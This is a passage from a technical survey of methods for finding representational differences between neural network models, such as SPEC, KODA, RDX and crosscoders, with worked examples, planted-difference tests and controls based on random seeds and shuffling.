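To check that the groups existed in only one model, the researchers ran k-means 50 times on each model's embeddings and compared the clusters with SPEC's groups. The clusters matched the groups more closely in the model where SPEC had found them. This is a useful check on the calculation, but it isn't independent, because SPEC had selected the groups from the same embeddings.

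A closer test used two of the groups DINOv2 formed from animal photos, black cats and black-and-white cats. For each group, the test averaged the embeddings of the top four images and measured how similar eight other images were to that average, four from the same group and four random. DINOv2 ranked the group members first, while CLIP placed some random cats above them. The result is easy to interpret, but it covers only two groups and eight test images for each.

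### Text embeddings

The paper also applies SPEC to text, comparing CLIP's text embeddings with those of RoBERTa, a language model. The first data set contained 10,000 descriptions written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Each described a man or woman with a given profession, emotion, action and object, such as a carpenter holding a camera.

CLIP's top groups were based on the objects, including one group of sentences about cameras and photography. RoBERTa's were based on profession and gender, including groups for female firefighters and female carpenters. Comparing CLIP with E5, another text embedding model, gave similar results.

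These sentences are an easy case for SPEC. They draw on ten professions, ten objects and two genders, so an even choice would give about 1,000 sentences per object and 500 per combination of profession and gender. Ordinary text rarely divides into such large, regular groups.

A second test used 10,000 passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) each from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RoBERTa was better at grouping passages on military operations, ecology, historical figures and music, and CLIP was better at grouping those on entertainment, sports and science. On 120,000 image captions, E5 grouped descriptions of animals interacting, but RoBERTa did not. People named the topics by reading the top passages, and the topics are broad enough that other readers might name them differently.

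### SPEC-diff, a distance between two models

The largest absolute value among D's eigenvalues also serves as a single score, called SPEC-diff. It is 0 when the two kernel matrices are identical and rises with the strength of the largest grouping difference. For P and Q, it is 1/3 with the simplified kernel and 0.25 with the Gaussian kernel at σ = 2.7.

SPEC-diff can distinguish cases that a correlation between distances can't. The correlation with P is 0.92 both for Q and for R, the model that only moved the 5s a little further away. With σ = 2.7, SPEC-diff is 0.25 for Q and 0.07 for R.

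This score depends only on the strongest difference, so two models that disagree about one large group can score the same as two that disagree about ten. Jalali and colleagues also describe a version that adds up the squares of all the eigenvalues, which would reflect every difference. The eigenvalues are also proportional to group size, so among 10,000 items, a group of 20 can't produce an eigenvalue much above 0.002, however tightly one model clusters its items.

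### SPEC-align, training one model towards another

SPEC-align adds SPEC-diff to a model's usual training loss, so training reduces the largest grouping difference from a chosen reference model. The top eigenvectors of Γ give the gradient used to adjust the model's weights.

Jalali and colleagues used it to move CLIP towards DINOv2. Afterwards, CLIP grouped the photos with added labels by their content and the dogs mostly by breed. They also trained linear probes on the frozen embeddings to classify ImageNet photos. CLIP's accuracy rose from 67.20% to 73.93% according to the main text, but from 73.50% to 76.45% according to an appendix. DINOv2's accuracy is 78.99% in both, so CLIP closed slightly more than half of the gap with either set of figures.

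The paper is also inconsistent about the training data, which are ImageNet photos in one place and MS-COCO photos with captions in another. If CLIP was trained on ImageNet, some of the gain could come from the extra ImageNet photos rather than from DINOv2's grouping. Training on the same photos without the SPEC-diff term would help separate the two explanations.

The researchers moved CLIP's text embeddings towards those of the language model T5-XL in the same way. SPEC-diff fell and the kernel matrices became more similar, as intended, but that alone doesn't show that the embeddings became more useful.

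Mugisha and Irakiza consider their RDX-based training the first to build an analysis of representational differences directly into distillation. SPEC-align is a close precedent, since it also trains one model to reduce its differences from another.

### KODA, a stricter search

*KODA* (Wu, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) is a successor to SPEC and shares two of its authors. It argues that subtracting kernels can pick out a group that isn't weak in the second model. If a group is very strong in the first model and moderately strong in the second, the difference can still be large. An eigenvector may also combine several effects.

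KODA (Kernel Optimization for Discrepancy Analysis) looks for the list x, whose squared entries add up to 1, that makes xᵀK₁x as large as possible, and adds the missing requirement that xᵀK₂x stay below a chosen limit. It does this by calculating the top eigenvector of K₁ − λK₂ for different values of λ. A larger λ penalises grouping in the second model more heavily, and SPEC always uses λ = 1. To find further groups, KODA repeats the search and requires each new list to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

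Two groups can still share a list. In the simplified six-digit case, a list with equal numbers for the 3s and zeros elsewhere gives 2 for P and 1 for Q. Giving the 5s numbers of the opposite sign leaves P's value at 2 and reduces Q's to 0. The strict limit therefore favours the combined list, which SPEC returns.

On animal photos, Wu and colleagues measured the ratio of xᵀK₁x to xᵀK₂x for DINOv2 against CLIP. With the strictest limit on xᵀK₂x, KODA's top result was about 20 times higher than SPEC's. But this measure favours KODA, which maximises xᵀK₁x under that limit, whereas SPEC maximises the difference between the two values. A weak group can also have a high ratio. For example, values of 0.012 and 0.0002 give a ratio of 60, while 0.30 and 0.10 give a ratio of 3 despite a much larger difference.

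A retrieval test gives better evidence that the groups matter. KODA selected photos and captions on which CLIP and SigLIP, another image–text model, differed. CLIP found the right caption for 32.6% of photos in the full MS-COCO set but only 18% in the selection, while SigLIP's score fell from 42.6% to 34%. All the scores for the selection are whole percentages, which suggests it contained only about 100 pairs.

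KODA also extends the method to items with two parts, such as captioned images. It multiplies the similarity of the images by the similarity of the captions, so two items count as similar only if both parts are similar. Its experiments cover image models and image–text models but not large language models, so SPEC's comparisons of text embeddings remain the closest evidence for text.

### Choosing between SPEC and RDX

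No one appears to have compared SPEC and RDX directly. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared RDX with methods that analyse each model separately, and Wu and colleagues compared KODA with SPEC. Plain subtraction gave weak results in the RDX tests, but this doesn't show that SPEC would also do poorly, because a Gaussian kernel with a suitable bandwidth already gives distant pairs almost no weight.

For tens of thousands of items, SPEC is the practical choice. Jalali and colleagues applied it to about 120,000 images and captions, while the RDX experiments used at most 5,000 images. Using more items also makes the groups more stable. In Wu and colleagues' tests, KODA's groups were highly stable with 16,000 items but varied more with 2,000.

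SPEC also has the stronger theory, although its guarantee covers only fairly large groups. Its eigenvalues show how strong each difference is, and they are all zero if the models are identical. RDX returns as many groups as the user requests, even when the models are identical.

RDX is the better choice for a few thousand items when the differences of interest involve near neighbours or when some regions are much denser than others. A nearest neighbour has rank 1 however far away it is, so RDX can find both tight and loose groups with the same settings. SPEC applies one bandwidth to all of a model's embeddings, so it can miss a slightly looser pair, as the row for σ = 0.5 shows. The type of kernel also matters. Wu and colleagues got different groups when they replaced the Gaussian kernel with cosine similarity.

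RDX has its own settings, including the number of groups, but it doesn't need a cutoff distance for similarity. It also assigns each item to one cluster, so users don't have to separate the positive and negative ends of an eigenvector.

Both methods are quick enough to run on up to about 5,000 items. A group that both find is less likely to be an artifact of the chosen bandwidth or of using ranks. For a larger set, one option is to run SPEC on everything and then RDX on a sample of SPEC's top items plus a random selection of the rest. RDX then ranks neighbours only within the sample, so a group can look tighter or looser than it would in the full set.

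## Testing a method on differences planted in advance

RDX and SPEC both return groups of items, and the groups usually look plausible. Nobody knows beforehand how two real models differ, so there is no known answer to check the groups against. In a planted test, a researcher instead builds two models that differ in a way chosen in advance, runs the method on them and checks whether that difference appears in the groups.

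The items have to include some that the two models were trained to group differently. If one network has learned to treat upside-down digits as separate classes, a set of ordinary digits won't reveal the difference. The models should otherwise be as alike as possible, or the method may correctly report a difference that nobody planted. It also helps to confirm that the training had the intended effect, because changing a network's labels gives strong reason to expect different embeddings but doesn't guarantee them.

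The ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues applies the same idea to similarity scores, which only have to rate the right pairs of models as more similar. A method that finds groups must also return the right items. Kondapaneni and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of this kind, planting differences in digit networks and in embeddings of bird photos.

### Digit networks with changed labels

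Kondapaneni and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had 64 output numbers, and all started from the same random seed. One was trained on the original labels. For another, they relabelled every 5 as a 3, so its training did not require it to tell the two digits apart. For a third, they relabelled every 9 as a 4.

Four more networks learned from data that included mirrored digits, two with left–right mirror images and two with top–bottom ones. In each pair, one network learned the original labels, so a mirrored 6 still counted as a 6, and the other learned new labels for the mirrored digits. The first should mix mirrored and ordinary digits, while the second should separate them.

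Each comparison used 5,000 images, and each method produced three grids per network. These are the results for four of the five comparisons. The counts for k-means and matrix factorization show how many grids the researchers judged related to the planted difference.

| Networks compared | RDX | k-means | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9s labelled as 4s, against ordinary | Grids focused on the planted difference | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
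| 5s labelled as 3s, against 9s labelled as 4s | Mixed 3s and 5s in one network, mixed 4s and 9s in the other | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Left–right mirroring, old against new labels | Mixed 3s, 6s and 9s with old labels, no mixing with new labels | Confusing grids | 2 of 6 |
| Top–bottom mirroring, old against new labels | Mixed 6s, 7s and 9s with old labels, no mixing with new labels | Unfocused grids | Unfocused grids |

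The comparison between the two relabelled networks is the most convincing. Handwritten 3s often resemble 5s, and 4s often resemble 9s, so a method that only returned look-alike digits might seem to pass a test on either pair. Here the right answer depends on the direction of the comparison, and RDX was right in both directions. It also showed that the network with relabelled 9s organised its 3s better than the other network did, as expected, since only the other network had lost the distinction between 3s and 5s.

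The top–bottom result is harder to judge by eye. One of the three groups from the network with new labels consists of 3s. A 3 mirrored from top to bottom still looks much like a 3, so a grid could contain both mirrored and ordinary 3s without a viewer noticing. The other two groups, mirrored 2s and mirrored 5s, are easier to judge.

The fifth comparison was between the network with relabelled 5s and the ordinary one. RDX showed the mixing in the relabelled network. In the other direction, all three grids contained cleanly grouped 3s. The ordinary network should also group its 5s together, but no grid showed them. RDX therefore showed only part of the planted difference, perhaps because three grids leave little room for a second digit.

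### Bird embeddings with one concept deleted

Retraining a network can change more than a researcher intends. For the bird photos, Kondapaneni and colleagues avoided this by deleting one number from each embedding. They used a concept bottleneck model, which scores a photo on 112 human-defined concepts, such as "spotted wing", and then predicts the species from these scores. They compared the embedding made up of all 112 scores with the same embedding after one score was removed.

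We can work out exactly how this changes the distances. If sᵢ and sⱼ are the deleted scores of two photos, then

(complete distance)² = (reduced distance)² + (sᵢ − sⱼ)².

Deleting the spotted-wing score brings birds with different scores closer together and leaves the distance between birds with the same score unchanged. Suppose that in the reduced embedding, a spotted bird (score 1) is at a distance of 1 from another spotted bird and 0.8 from a plain one (score 0). The plain bird is nearer. In the complete embedding, its distance rises to √(0.64 + 1) = 1.28, so the other spotted bird, still at a distance of 1, is nearer.

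RDX's groups fit this calculation. The groups for the reduced embedding mixed photos with and without spotted wings, while those for the complete embedding consisted mostly of spotted birds. Matrix factorization returned groups of yellow birds, seabirds and black birds, which were unrelated to spots and looked the same for both embeddings.

Deleting the "yellow back" score produced groups that mixed yellow-headed, black-backed birds with black-headed, yellow-backed ones. This result was less obvious, because the reduced embedding at first seemed to group colourful birds better than the complete one. Red birds also appeared among the yellow ones, which suggests that the concept scores don't separate red from yellow well. A sparse autoencoder again gave grids of bird types that looked the same for both embeddings.

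Kondapaneni and colleagues also deleted the scores for a yellow crown, an eyebrow and a duck-like shape. Across the bird comparisons, RDX had a higher success rate than the other methods, especially for groups found in the complete embedding.

The deletion test is cleaner than the digit tests, because every difference in distance comes from the deleted score. It is also less realistic, because retraining a model would rarely change one number and leave the other 111 unchanged.

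### Why analysing each model separately missed the difference

The competing methods process one model at a time, and a person then compares the results. K-means shows the images nearest the centre of each cluster. Non-negative matrix factorization describes each embedding as a sum of a few learned concept vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that can't be negative. It then shows the images with the largest coefficients for each concept. Where embeddings contain negative numbers, the researchers used a variant that allows them. A sparse autoencoder also learns concepts, but with a penalty that keeps most coefficients at or near zero.

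Clustering P and Q separately can miss a difference, as the six digits from the earlier sections show. With two clusters, k-means puts the 3s and 5s in one and the 0s in the other for both P and Q, so the difference doesn't appear. With three clusters, it groups 3a with 3b and 5a with 5b in P, but 3a with 5a and 3b with 5b in Q, so we can easily see that Q mixes the 3s and 5s. Separate clustering can therefore work if the clusters are at least as fine as the difference, but we don't usually know in advance how fine that is.

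The digit tests were demanding for the baselines because each one had only three groups for ten digits, or for twenty types of image when mirrored digits were included. RDX also had three groups, but it could use all of them for differences. The sparse autoencoders had as many learned features as there were grids to show, which was three or five. People normally use far more, so these tests provide little evidence of how a large sparse autoencoder would perform.

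A fairer baseline would group the items into small clusters using one model, measure how far apart each cluster's members are in the other model, and show the clusters that spread out most. For the six digits with three clusters, this would pick the 3s and the 5s in P and leave out the 0s, as RDX does. The published baselines don't include this step, so we can't tell how much of RDX's advantage comes from its difference matrix rather than from using both models.

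### Two checkpoints with 94% and 98% accuracy

The baselines had a better chance in the comparison mentioned earlier, between an early training checkpoint (94% accuracy) and the final one (98%). Kondapaneni and colleagues used 500 images each of the digits 3, 5 and 8, so three groups were enough for each digit to have its own.

This difference is only partly planted. The researchers expected the classes to overlap slightly more in the early checkpoint, but they did not choose which images would overlap.

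Matrix factorization produced nearly the same image grids for both checkpoints because the grids show only the images with the largest coefficients. In both checkpoints, one learned concept had its largest coefficients for ordinary 5s. The same concept also had noticeable coefficients for 3s and 8s in the early checkpoint and smaller ones in the final checkpoint, but the grids didn't show this difference.

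K-means had a similar problem, because the images near the centres of the clusters were effectively the same. With the sparse autoencoder, all three grids for the early checkpoint contained mostly 3s, while one grid for the final checkpoint mixed 5s with 8s. Someone who saw only these grids might wrongly conclude that the early checkpoint separated the digits better. Kondapaneni and colleagues think this probably reflects random variation in the concepts that a sparse autoencoder learns.

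Reading the coefficients for a single image didn't help much either. The sparse autoencoder represented one ordinary-looking 5 as a weighted sum of two concepts, one for strangely written 5s and 8s and one for normal 8s. It is hard to see from the two concepts' grids why their sum should be a normal 5.

When RDX compared the early checkpoint with the later one, it found the mixed styles of 3s, 5s and 8s described earlier. In the reverse direction, it found clean groups of unusually written 3s and 5s, but no group of 8s.

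RDX's groups contained no 8s, and the researchers checked this result with a method that doesn't depend on neighbour ranks. They trained a linear classifier on each checkpoint's embeddings and measured how often the two classifiers gave the same answer. The classifiers agreed on 95% of the 3s, 95% of the 5s and 98% of the 8s. The checkpoints therefore differed least on the digit that RDX had left out, which is good evidence that its groups reflected real differences between the checkpoints. The check doesn't measure how much of the four-point gap in accuracy these groups explain.

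On the project's website, Kondapaneni and colleagues turn this comparison into a matching game in which visitors see the grids and guess which checkpoint each set describes. The researchers' own impression was that the baseline grids were hard to match, but they already knew the answer. Recording the guesses of people who didn't know it would be a better test.

### What the binary success rate measures

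For a score that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, Kondapaneni and colleagues used the binary success rate, as they did when comparing versions of RDX. For groups that a method finds in model A, it is

(number of pairs in the groups with r_A < r_B) / (number of pairs in the groups),

where r_A and r_B are the neighbour ranks of a pair in the two models. Ranks aren't symmetric, so it makes sense to count each pair once from each item. A grid of nine images then contains 72 comparisons.

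RDX's two groups for P, 3a with 3b and 5a with 5b, contain four comparisons. All four have a lower rank in P, so the success rate is 1. K-means with three clusters finds the same two groups, but also returns the 0s, whose ranks are the same in both models. Ties don't count as successes, so the success rate is 4/6, or 0.67. With two clusters, only 4 of the 14 comparisons succeed, a rate of 0.29.

RDX scored higher than every baseline on the planted digit and bird comparisons, partly because the score measures what RDX selects for. A pair counts as a success when r_A is smaller than r_B, which is exactly when its entry in the difference matrix G is negative, and RDX looks for pairs with strongly negative entries. The central image in each grid is involved in 16 of the 72 comparisons, and RDX chose the other eight images for their high affinity to it. The researchers also used the success rate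 to choose γ. The baselines never use the second model, so they can't favour pairs that are further apart in that model.

A method can also get a high score without finding anything of interest. If two items are each other's nearest neighbours in A, both ranks are 1 and can't be lower in B, so each comparison succeeds unless the rank in B is also 1. A method that ignored B and returned only such pairs could score close to 1 whenever the two models had different nearest neighbours, even if every change was tiny. This is because the score counts a change from rank 1 to rank 2 the same as a change from rank 1 to rank 2,000.

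In a large data set with few ties, about half of random pairs should have a lower rank in A, so a rate of 0.55 would mean very little.

#### Equal scores, different pictures

Methods with equal success rates can produce very different groups, so Kondapaneni and colleagues describe the score as a stand-in for what they want to know and say that researchers should always look at the images too. Their example is the earlier comparison of the rank version of RDX with the version that uses rescaled distances. Two of the rescaled version's three grids for the ordinary network were unrelated to the relabelled 5s.

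The preprint gives these success rates for the two versions:

| Success rate calculated from | Rank version, relabelled against ordinary | Rescaled version, relabelled against ordinary | Rank version, ordinary against relabelled | Rescaled version, ordinary against relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Rescaled distances | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The numbers in the table don't match the preprint's own description, reported earlier. According to that description, the rank version does better when scored with ranks, and the rescaled version does well either way. In the table, the rank version does better when scored with rescaled distances, and the rescaled version does worse.

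The labels of the two rows are probably the wrong way round. If we swap them, the rank version scores 0.95 and 0.97 with ranks and falls to 0.80 and 0.82 with rescaled distances, as the text describes. Each version then also scores best with its own type of distance, as we would expect. The swap doesn't resolve everything, because the rescaled version would still have a score of 0.63, which few people would call good.

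The order of the rows affects the argument about the score. As printed, the rank-based success rate is higher for the version with two unrelated grids (0.88) than for the version with none (0.82), which makes it look like a poor guide to the pictures. In the corrected table, with the labels swapped, the rate is 0.97 for the version whose grids all showed the planted difference and 0.81 for the other, which would make it look like a fairly good guide. These figures are worth checking against Kondapaneni and colleagues' NeurIPS version, or recalculating, before citing them. *Representational Difference Explanations Checkpoints and Data* (2025) contains trained networks from the experiments and supplementary data for the bird comparisons.

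#### Scoring against the planted change itself

A planted test doesn't really need the success rate, because the groups can be checked against the known change. If 5s were relabelled as 3s for one network, the groups found in it should contain both digits. In a set with 500 images of each digit, about 2% of pairs consist of a 3 and a 5. In a grid with four 3s and five 5s, 20 of the 36 pairs do, or 56%. The share of 3-5 pairs doesn't depend on ranks, distances or any setting of RDX, and it treats methods the same whether or not they use both models. For the ordinary network, the corresponding measure is the share of grids that contain only 3s or only 5s.

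Kondapaneni and colleagues judged the grids by eye instead. That is probably good enough for the digits, because a grid of mixed 3s and 5s is easy to tell from a random selection. Judging by eye would be less reliable for birds with spotted wings, which take some care to recognise.

### How small a difference can a method find?

The planted differences in the digit networks are large. Relabelling the 5s affects 500 of the 5,000 images directly, and the 3s they join make up another 500. A real update to a model may change how it treats only a few dozen images, and these tests don't show whether RDX would find such a small change.

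A researcher could test this by planting smaller differences, for instance by adding a small mark to some of the 5s, relabeling only the marked ones as 3s, and repeating the test with 200, 50 and 10 marked images in the comparison set. The size at which the group disappears from the results would be a rough detection limit. The limit would apply only to that method, those settings and that number of requested groups, but it would make an empty result much easier to interpret, since finding no group could otherwise mean either that the models agree or that the group is too small to detect.

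The ReSi benchmark offers a good way to vary the strength of a planted difference. Klabunde and colleagues trained networks with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels randomized, though not every data set had all five levels. They trained five networks at each level, which shows how much the results vary between training runs. The digit tests of RDX used one network per type of change, so we don't know how often RDX would find the same groups if the networks were retrained.

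In their test with artificial clues to the labels, Klabunde and colleagues also put clues on the test items, but chose those clues at random. If the clues had matched the labels, a network that relied on them and one that ignored them could have grouped the items in much the same way. Random clues break the link between clue and label, so the difference between the networks becomes visible. For the same reason, the comparison set for the marked 5s should include marked images of other digits, to show whether the network responds to the mark alone or only to the mark on a 5.

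### Methods that compare learned concepts

Several recent methods describe differences between models using concepts rather than groups of items. They first learn concepts, such as "blue jay tail", and then check whether both models represent them. RDX's tests included simple versions of this approach, but not the methods built specifically for comparing models.

#### Matched visual concepts

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* introduced a method called RSVC, and its three authors later developed RDX. Kondapaneni (2025), in *Aligning and Comparing Vision Representations to Improve Understanding and Performance*, describes the steps. The method cuts images into patches and runs them through both models. It then factorizes the first model's table of activations, A₁, as

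A₁ ≈ U₁W₁,

where each row of W₁ is a concept and each column of U₁ contains the strength of one concept in every patch. Next, it fits a linear map that predicts these strengths from the second model's activations. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths. A low score means that the concept can't easily be recovered from the second model, so it may be unique to the first.

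*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* also tests its method, RSVC, on a planted difference. The researchers added a pink square to training images so that one network should learn to use it and the other to ignore it as noise. RSVC found a concept in the first network that responded mainly to the pink square, and its similarity to the second network was almost zero. Two other concepts still had high similarity, so the change had not disturbed everything else. The paper also reports that concepts found in only one model can account for some of the differences between real models.

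RSVC measures whether a concept can be recovered from the second model, not whether that model groups the items by it. In the six-digit example, P has only one number per item, so a factorization gives it only one concept, the position on the line. The best linear prediction of this position from Q correlates with the true values at 0.965. RSVC would therefore score Q as sharing P's only concept almost perfectly, although Q mixes the 3s and 5s. With more numbers per item, a separate concept could distinguish 3s from 5s, but the factorization would have to find it.

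#### Universal sparse autoencoders

RSVC learns concepts for each model separately, then matches them. The matches are often imperfect, and Kondapaneni and colleagues say that partially overlapping concepts can be difficult to interpret. Universal sparse autoencoders, which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoid the matching step by learning one list of concepts for several models. Each model has its own encoder, which turns an embedding into concept strengths, and its own decoder, which turns the strengths back into an embedding. During training, the strengths calculated from one model's embedding must reconstruct the other models' embeddings as well as that model's own.

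Concept 17 therefore has the same meaning in every model, and we can compare how strongly each model's encoder responds to the same image. The drawback, according to Kondapaneni and colleagues, is that the autoencoder must be retrained for each new set of models and data. It is also designed to find what the models share. A concept that only one model has is of little use for reconstructing the others, so the autoencoder is less likely to learn it.

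#### Crosscoders for language models

A crosscoder also learns one list of concepts, but it calculates the strengths from both models' embeddings at once. Researchers use crosscoders to compare language models, for example before and after fine-tuning. The items are then tokens in context, and a concept might be a topic, a tone or a type of request. If a and b are a token's embeddings in the two models, a basic crosscoder minimises

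‖a − Σⱼ fⱼaⱼ‖² + ‖b − Σⱼ fⱼbⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖).

Here fⱼ is the strength of concept j for that token, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the vectors that represent the concept in the two models. The first two terms measure how well the concepts reconstruct the embeddings. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps the number of active concepts small. If aⱼ and bⱼ have similar lengths after training, both models use the concept. If the length of bⱼ is near zero, the concept seems to exist only in the first model.

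That last reading can be wrong, because the penalty shortens the vectors. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and its true vector in the second model has length s. Training then chooses the length d that minimises (s − d)² + λd, which is s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, true lengths of 1 and 0.15 become 0.8 and 0. In the second case, the concept looks exclusive to the first model, although the second has a weak version of it. Before calling a concept new, a researcher should check whether its strength helps to predict the part of the second model's embeddings that the reconstruction misses.

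#### What concepts add to groups of items

Concepts suit items with several parts better than clusters do. A photo of a blue jay in flight can have high values for both "blue jay tail" and "sky", but RDX has to put the whole photo in one cluster. In text, the difference may lie in a few words of a long passage, and a crosscoder can locate those words because it works token by token.

A single concept can also cover a property that comes in degrees, such as roundness, which RDX would split into groups. Once a method has learned its concepts, it can score new items without recalculating all the distances. A researcher can also remove a concept's vector from an embedding and see how the model's output changes, which would help show whether the difference matters.

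These advantages depend on learning the right concepts. Otherwise, the results can be misleading, as the grids for the 94% checkpoint were. Kondapaneni and colleagues doubt that learning concepts with a single clear meaning would solve the problem, because two models could still divide a property like roundness at different points, and most images would still combine several concepts. RDX, by contrast, produces a list of items that anyone can check against the two distance matrices.

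Researchers could use the same planted differences to compare the two approaches. On the pink-square networks, RDX should find that images with the square are grouped together only in the network that learned to use it. On the relabelled digits, a concept method should find a concept that separates 3s from 5s in the ordinary network and is weak or absent in the other. Running both methods on both cases would show where each one fails, which comparing real models can't do when nobody knows the right answer.

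## Ruling out differences that are not real

A planted test shows that a method can find a difference that exists. But both methods return something for almost any pair of models, so the groups found in two real models could still be due to chance. A user therefore needs controls, which are extra comparisons where the difference of interest is absent or one possible cause of it has been removed.

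### Two training runs that differ only in the seed

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and often the order of its training examples, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds give somewhat different embeddings. If a new model mixes some 3s and 5s that the old one keeps apart, another run of the old recipe might have mixed them too.

To check whether a difference comes from the random seed, the developer can train the old model again with a different seed and compare the two old runs, using the same method and settings. Any groups that appear in this comparison come from the seed. With RDX, the number of groups means nothing, so the developer can compare their mean affinity instead. With SPEC, the developer can compare the size of the eigenvalues. If the groups between the two old runs are about as strong as those between the old and new models, the change of recipe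 probably didn't cause the latter. A group is also suspect if it appears when the new model is compared with one old run but not with the other.

The seed can have a large effect. The 710 low-scoring CIFAR-10 images that Kolling and colleagues found came from networks that differed only in their starting weights. If two different architectures gave 800 such images, the seed alone could account for most of them.

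How much the seed matters also depends on the measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared five pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the other network from layers 4 and 10 of the same network, so the effect of depth stood out from the effect of the seed. With a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, a change of seed could outweigh even a large change in depth, so such a measure would hide many real differences.

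Several runs of each model are better than two. Ten runs, five of each model, can be split into two sets of five in 126 ways. If the models did not differ, the split by model would have a 1 in 126 chance of giving a larger difference than every other split. With three runs of each model there are only ten splits, so the chance would be 1 in 10.

For the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues used 25 BERT models that other researchers had pretrained with different seeds. For the language models ALBERT and SmolLM2, they started from a single pretrained model and repeated only the fine-tuning. The differences between those runs reflect only variation in fine-tuning, so they set too low a baseline for comparing two models that were pretrained separately.

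Many people compare large models that they download and can't afford to retrain. They can still find real differences between two particular models, which may be enough for someone choosing between them, but they can't attribute those differences to the architecture or the training method.

The comparison methods also involve chance. SPEC draws random vectors to approximate the Gaussian kernel, and the k-means step in spectral clustering usually starts from random positions. Rerunning the method on the same embeddings with a new seed takes little compute, and a group that doesn't reappear isn't worth interpreting.

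### Shuffling the items

Another control leaves the first model's embeddings unchanged and shuffles the rows of the second model's embedding table, so that items are paired with other items' embeddings. The second model's clusters keep their shapes but now contain random items, so any remaining agreement between the two models is due to chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a correction for any similarity score. They calculate the score for K random shuffles and report

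p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

In most of their tests on artificial data, K is 200. They also take a threshold τ, the value that about 95% of the scores don't exceed, and rescale the real score s to

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. Perfect agreement stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

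For the six digits, we can work out all the shuffles. Each model's nearest neighbours form three pairs, and six digits can be paired in 15 ways. One of these pairings shares all three pairs with P, six share exactly one, and eight share none. P and Q share one pair, the 0s, so their neighbourhood overlap is 0.33. A shuffle gives an overlap at least this high 7 times in 15, so this result is no evidence of agreement. Six items are too few for the test, since even a perfect match would occur by chance 1 time in 15.

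#### Why unrelated models can look similar

Raw CKA is well above zero for unrelated models if their embeddings have many columns relative to the number of items. Every item has a large dot product with itself in both models, so the diagonals of the two tables match even when nothing else does. Gröger and colleagues show that this baseline grows with d/n, the number of columns divided by the number of items. If both embeddings have d columns of independent random numbers with equal spread, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). That is 0.5 when there are as many columns as items, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many columns as items.

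Neighbourhood overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on k and n, not on the width of the embeddings.

Searching for the best-matching layers adds another bias. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs of layers, and the highest of 288 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers of the second model at once, repeat the whole search and record the highest score. The highest score from the unshuffled data then has to exceed those from the shuffles.

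#### What survived the correction

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that more capable models converge on a shared representation, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. For each score, they measured how strongly it rose with the ability of the language model:

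| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Much of the apparent trend in the global scores came from the models' width and depth. After correction, the trend in the neighbourhood scores remained, but CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between close items, showed no agreement. The models therefore agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were.

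Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the scores Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. Neighbourhood overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, so either difference could explain the result.

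To separate them, You et al. needed a global score that ignores distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n items with the smallest total length, and counted the links the two trees share. The tree runs 3a–3b–5a–5b–0a–0b in P and 3a–5a–3b–5b–0a–0b in Q. Three of the five links are the same (3b–5a, 5b–0a and 0a–0b), so the score is 0.6.

After the same shuffling correction, this global score also showed robust agreement that generally grew with model capacity. You and colleagues then gave each common link or neighbour a weight of

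exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the rescaled distances in the two models, and τ here controls how closely they must match. With τ = 1, a link twice as long in one model counts half. With τ = 0.01, a mismatch of only 1% reduces the weight to 0.37. Agreement weakened at both scales as the requirement became stricter. Their strictest setting, 0.0001, is so demanding that a low score there is unsurprising, but the steady decline supports their view that the models share relationships between items more than distances.

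Distances between items seem to differ between models even when the models agree on which items are neighbours. Someone looking for groups that appear in only one model therefore has reason to take changes in neighbours more seriously than changes in distance. The evidence comes from comparing image or video models with text models, so two image models might agree more closely on distances.

#### What shuffling shows about groups

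Shuffling tests whether two models agree more than they would by chance, not whether a difference between them is real. A shuffled comparison shows how strong the groups look when the models have nothing in common. This gives a rough upper limit on the difference, and comparing seeds gives the lower limit.

With the simplified kernel from the previous examples, SPEC-diff for P and Q is 1/3. Shuffled versions of Q give 1/3, 0.29 or 0, so no shuffle produces a larger difference than the real one. In a large data set, the first thing to suspect when a result is close to the shuffled maximum is a mistake, such as two lists of items in different orders.

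Gröger and colleagues warn that an ordinary shuffle isn't valid when the items come in clusters, such as several frames from one video. The shuffle then has to preserve the clusters. Similarly, shuffling only within classes tests whether the models agree on anything beyond the classes. For P and Q, every such shuffle leaves the 0s paired with each other and each 3 paired with a 5. The overlap is always 0.33, so the models agree on nearest neighbours only in keeping the 0s together.

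### Repeating the comparison on other items

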